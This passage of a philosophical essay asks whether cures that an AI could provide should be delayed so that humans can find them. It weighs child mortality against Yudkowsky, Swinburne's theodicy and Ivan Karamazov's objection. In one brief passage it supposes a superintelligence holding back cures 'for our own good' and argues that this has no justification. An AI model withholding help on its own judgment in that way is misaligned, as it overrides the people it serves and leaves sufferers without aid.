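*Child mortality fell to a record low. Then progress stalled* (Parrou and Kraus, 2026) describes two boys born at the same moment, Aksel in Oslo and Abakar in N'Djamena, Chad. Abakar is 39 times more likely than Aksel to die before he is five. Four-fifths of children who die this young are in sub-Saharan Africa or Southern Asia. The researchers whose work would lead to a cure found by humans live disproportionately in richer countries, and the cure would complete their careers. If Abakar dies of malaria at two, he will have had no project that anyone else's achievement could redeem.

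Governments fund opera houses with money that could have bought vaccines for children abroad. A defender of the objection might conclude that waiting for a human cure would be no worse than what people ordinarily accept, but one could just as easily conclude that opera houses are harder to justify than most people think. Not paying for someone's treatment also seems less bad than having a free cure ready and keeping it from them.

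You can test the complaint about distribution by imagining that you must choose between the two histories without knowing who you would be in them. About 9.6 billion people will be alive at some time during the next ten years, if births continue at roughly their present rate. If humanity waits, your chance of being a child who dies before age five is about 1 in 220. If there are ten million researchers, as guessed earlier, your chance of being one of them is about 1 in 960. You would be more than four times as likely to be one of those children as one of the researchers, and this doesn't count adults who die of disease.

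People who knew only that they would be born during the wait would have even less reason to choose it. About one child in 27 now dies before the age of five, and the rest would be too young to help with the cure.

The test doesn't support the strict form of the reply, though. If the delay were one hour, your chance of being a child who died because of it would be about 1 in 15 million. People accept risks of about that size when they drive across town to a party, so someone who cared about human achievement could reasonably accept this one. Yet about 560 particular children would die, and it is hard to imagine explaining why to their parents. Whether the delay is acceptable depends on whether we judge it by the odds people faced beforehand or by what happens to those who die. The second seems the better guide when those people could so easily have been saved, but philosophers disagree about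 this in many other cases too.

### Rescue first

Yudkowsky worries as much as anyone about machines that leave people nothing important to do, but he doesn't want anyone to wait for rescue because of it. In *Amputation of Destiny* he says that when people need rescuing, "you rescue them as fast as possible, and then you're done." He calls this an overriding goal, which takes precedence over other goals until it is achieved.

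Yudkowsky's remark in *Free to Optimize* about not caring who cured cancer comes from one side of an imaginary argument. The speaker, who prefers the flat gift of a million dollars to the topping up, is told that he should care only about what works. He replies that people sometimes do, as with cancer, but that in running their own lives they care about "the journey as well as the destination". He goes on to develop the view that Yudkowsky defends in the rest of the post, so it is reasonable to take the remark as Yudkowsky's own.

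This division explains how Yudkowsky can object to the Minds in Banks's novels without objecting to their medicine. It also makes rescuing others a poor purpose for a life. Yudkowsky asks what the people in Banks's novels, who run missions to less advanced civilisations, will do when they run out of victims. If life were only about ending suffering, he says, one might as well end life. He wants the rescue to be quick partly because he thinks everything that makes life worth living comes after it or has nothing to do with it.

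Someone could accept all this and still doubt that the two kinds of problem are so separate. When a doctor cures patients, she is both rescuing them and doing her chosen life's work. Yudkowsky would have to answer that the patients' need for a cure comes first, and most doctors would probably agree.

### A father who delegates

Theologians considered whether a powerful being should solve everyone's problems long before anyone worried about AI. An all-powerful God could end disease immediately, and believers have to explain why he doesn't.

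Swinburne argues in *The Problem of Evil* that a good God might allow suffering because of what it lets people do for one another. He compares a God who always intervened to a father who asks his elder son to look after the younger one, but adds that he will watch every move and step in the moment anything goes wrong. The elder son could fairly reply that he isn't really sharing his father's work. In Swinburne's view, people have serious responsibility only if others will be badly off when they fail.

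Swinburne argues that disease gives people opportunities they would not have if nobody were ill. Patients can be brave, their friends can be kind, and scientists can spend their lives on something worthwhile. He mentions "the cooperative research of generations of research workers", along with the charity collectors and taxpayers who support them.

Swinburne considers a case close to a machine that publishes its cures, in which God gives everyone true beliefs about the causes of all diseases and leaves them only to decide whether to act. He thinks that would have been a worse gift. People would have had no need to investigate, and their moral choices would have been easier because they could be certain what good they were doing. He thinks people show the deepest commitment when they make an effort that may come to nothing.

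Swinburne also describes a "toy world" in which pain is a tenth as intense as it is now and lasts at most eight years in any life. People there have only a tenth as many choices, and their choices make a tenth of the difference. If they neglected the hungry, most would be fed anyway. Swinburne accepts that this world would have obvious advantages, but says God would still be perfectly good if he made a world where more depended on people.

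This is a better argument for the objection than any rule about plots. It doesn't require history to resemble a play, and it explains why the loss might be large, because people could no longer do the most important things they have ever done for one another. There is some truth in this argument. People who have nursed a sick relative sometimes say that it brought out the best in them, though they seldom wish that the relative had stayed ill for longer.

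Swinburne also argues that suffering can benefit the person who suffers, because it is a great good to be of use. When a fatal train crash leads to better signals, the victim's family may take comfort in the thought that he didn't die in vain. Likewise, patients are of use to the doctors who learn from them. To support this, Swinburne imagines someone who, before being born, can choose between two very short lives. She can have a few minutes of drug-induced pleasure that affect nobody else, or a few minutes of the pain of childbirth, which will bring a new person into existence. He thinks she should choose the childbirth.

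Many people would agree, but her choice is very different from choosing between waiting and taking the cure. She accepts the pain for herself, knows what it is for, and has no other way to have the child. A boy who dies of malaria during a ten-year wait never agreed to suffer, and the cure is available without his suffering.

Swinburne doesn't claim that humans may treat one another as God treats them. He thinks God has a right to let people suffer because he gave them life and everything good in it, much as parents, but not strangers, may send a child to a school she dislikes for the sake of the neighbourhood. God can also compensate people after death for a bad life, which no laboratory can do. Swinburne says that only God had the right to allow the slave trade and that "Humans had the duty to fight very hard against it".

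*God's less social side* (Times Higher Education, 1998) complained that Swinburne's book asked readers to admire in God what they would find horrible in humans. That may be a serious problem for Swinburne's God, but the distinction between God and humans is useful for thinking about AI. People who withheld a working cure would be claiming a right to allow suffering that Swinburne reserves for God. So would a superintelligence that held back for our own good, since it didn't give us life and couldn't make up for our suffering after death.

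His account may even support using AI to end disease. If God allows disease so that people will decide to fight it, then building an AI that ends it is one way to fight it. This might be the last great decision of that kind, but every successful cure also takes away someone else's chance to find it.

### The price of the ticket

Arguments like Swinburne's are centuries old, and the best-known answer to them comes from a novel, Dostoyevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov* (1880). The sceptical Ivan explains to his brother Alyosha, a novice monk, why he can't accept the world God made. Ivan talks mostly about children. In one story, an eight-year-old serf boy throws a stone and hurts the paw of a general's favourite dog. The general has the boy stripped and sets his hounds on him in front of his mother.

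Ivan is willing to suppose that one day everyone will see how such things fitted into a final harmony, and that the mother will embrace the general, but he still refuses to take part. He says the mother may forgive what she has suffered, but has no right to forgive what her child suffered. He doesn't deny that God exists, but he respectfully returns his ticket. He then asks Alyosha whether he would agree to make all humanity happy in the end if he had to found that happiness on the torture of one small child, and Alyosha says no.

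Ivan rejects universal happiness if one child must suffer for it, and that standard is probably too strict for practical use. People build railways knowing that somebody will die in the work, and few think every railway is a crime. His examples are also mostly of deliberate cruelty, whereas nobody intends malaria. But even a much weaker standard would condemn a decision to wait for a human cure, because the people who waited would be accepting 44 million deaths for the sake of a better story about how disease ended.

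Ivan also questions who is entitled to accept the suffering in return for the benefit, which a calculation of total benefit leaves out. Swinburne agrees with Kant that nobody should use people merely for the good of others, but takes this to mean only that the people used must benefit on balance. He thinks God may use people to a limited extent if he has given them a good life overall and they were in no position to choose. Swinburne refers to Ivan's speech only in a footnote, suggesting that readers imagine living as a suffering child.

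Delaying a cure so that humans can find it themselves is unusually open to the charge of using people. A researcher who wants AI left off so that humans can cure Alzheimer's needs people to go on having the disease, because otherwise she would have nothing to achieve. Her plan depends on their illness, even though she didn't cause it and would be glad to see it end. By contrast, when a regulator spends a year testing a drug for safety, some patients die in the meantime, but the tests would go just as well if they didn't.

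Speaks (2006), in *Swinburne’s response to the problem of evil*, compares a God who makes one person suffer for another's freedom with an evil doctor, but notes that God has a special authority and could not have asked people beforehand which world they wanted. Neither excuse applies here, because the researchers have no authority over the patients and anyone could ask the patients whether they would like to wait.

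Some patients might agree. An elderly mathematician with a slow disease could refuse the machine's drug because she would rather live to see humans cure it, and there would be nothing wrong with that. But a two-year-old can't make that choice, and Swinburne himself says that nobody is entitled to make an unselfish choice on someone else's behalf if it leaves that person worse off. (He exempts God's decisions about whom to create, since people who don't yet exist have no life for God to make worse.) By that rule, even Abakar's parents could not give up his chance of a cure for the sake of human achievement.

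### Problems that can wait

All of this concerns cases in which someone would suffer for the sake of the story. When nobody would, the looser form of the reply gives no reason to ignore who solves a problem. Suppose a superintelligence could find the same cures on the same day either by building on the records of old drug trials or by working everything out from physics. If it used the records, the trial volunteers would have helped find the cures, and no patient would be worse off. If there is any narrative value, the volunteers' contribution is a good enough reason to use the records.

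The same goes for a choice between two equally good ways of running a hospital, if one gives nurses more to decide. On the strict form of the reply, narrative value literally counts for nothing while others suffer. Anyone who accepts that would have to be indifferent even here, which is another reason to prefer the looser form.

Many questions in science can also wait. Nobody is in pain because historians can't read an ancient script or biologists don't know how some extinct animal raised its young. If the people who study these questions would rather work them out for themselves, a machine could leave them to it for fifty years with very little harm to anyone else. Other people would have to do without the answers, and some would die without learning them, but that is much less bad than dying of malaria. Even Yudkowsky's rule about rescue doesn't apply here, because there is nobody to rescue.

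For most of the history of mathematics, problems could stay unsolved without causing obvious harm. The Riemann hypothesis was open for more than 160 years, and it is hard to name anyone who died because of that. A mathematician who wished that machines had left it to humans for another decade was therefore asking for much less than a researcher who wanted machines to leave Alzheimer's alone.

It is hard to know in advance which scientific questions can wait without harming patients. In the 1940s, physicists measured how atomic nuclei behave in a magnetic field for reasons unrelated to tumours. The MRI scanners that doctors now use to find tumours depend on that work. If the physicists had done it ten years later, some of the people who needed a scan might have had to wait ten years longer.
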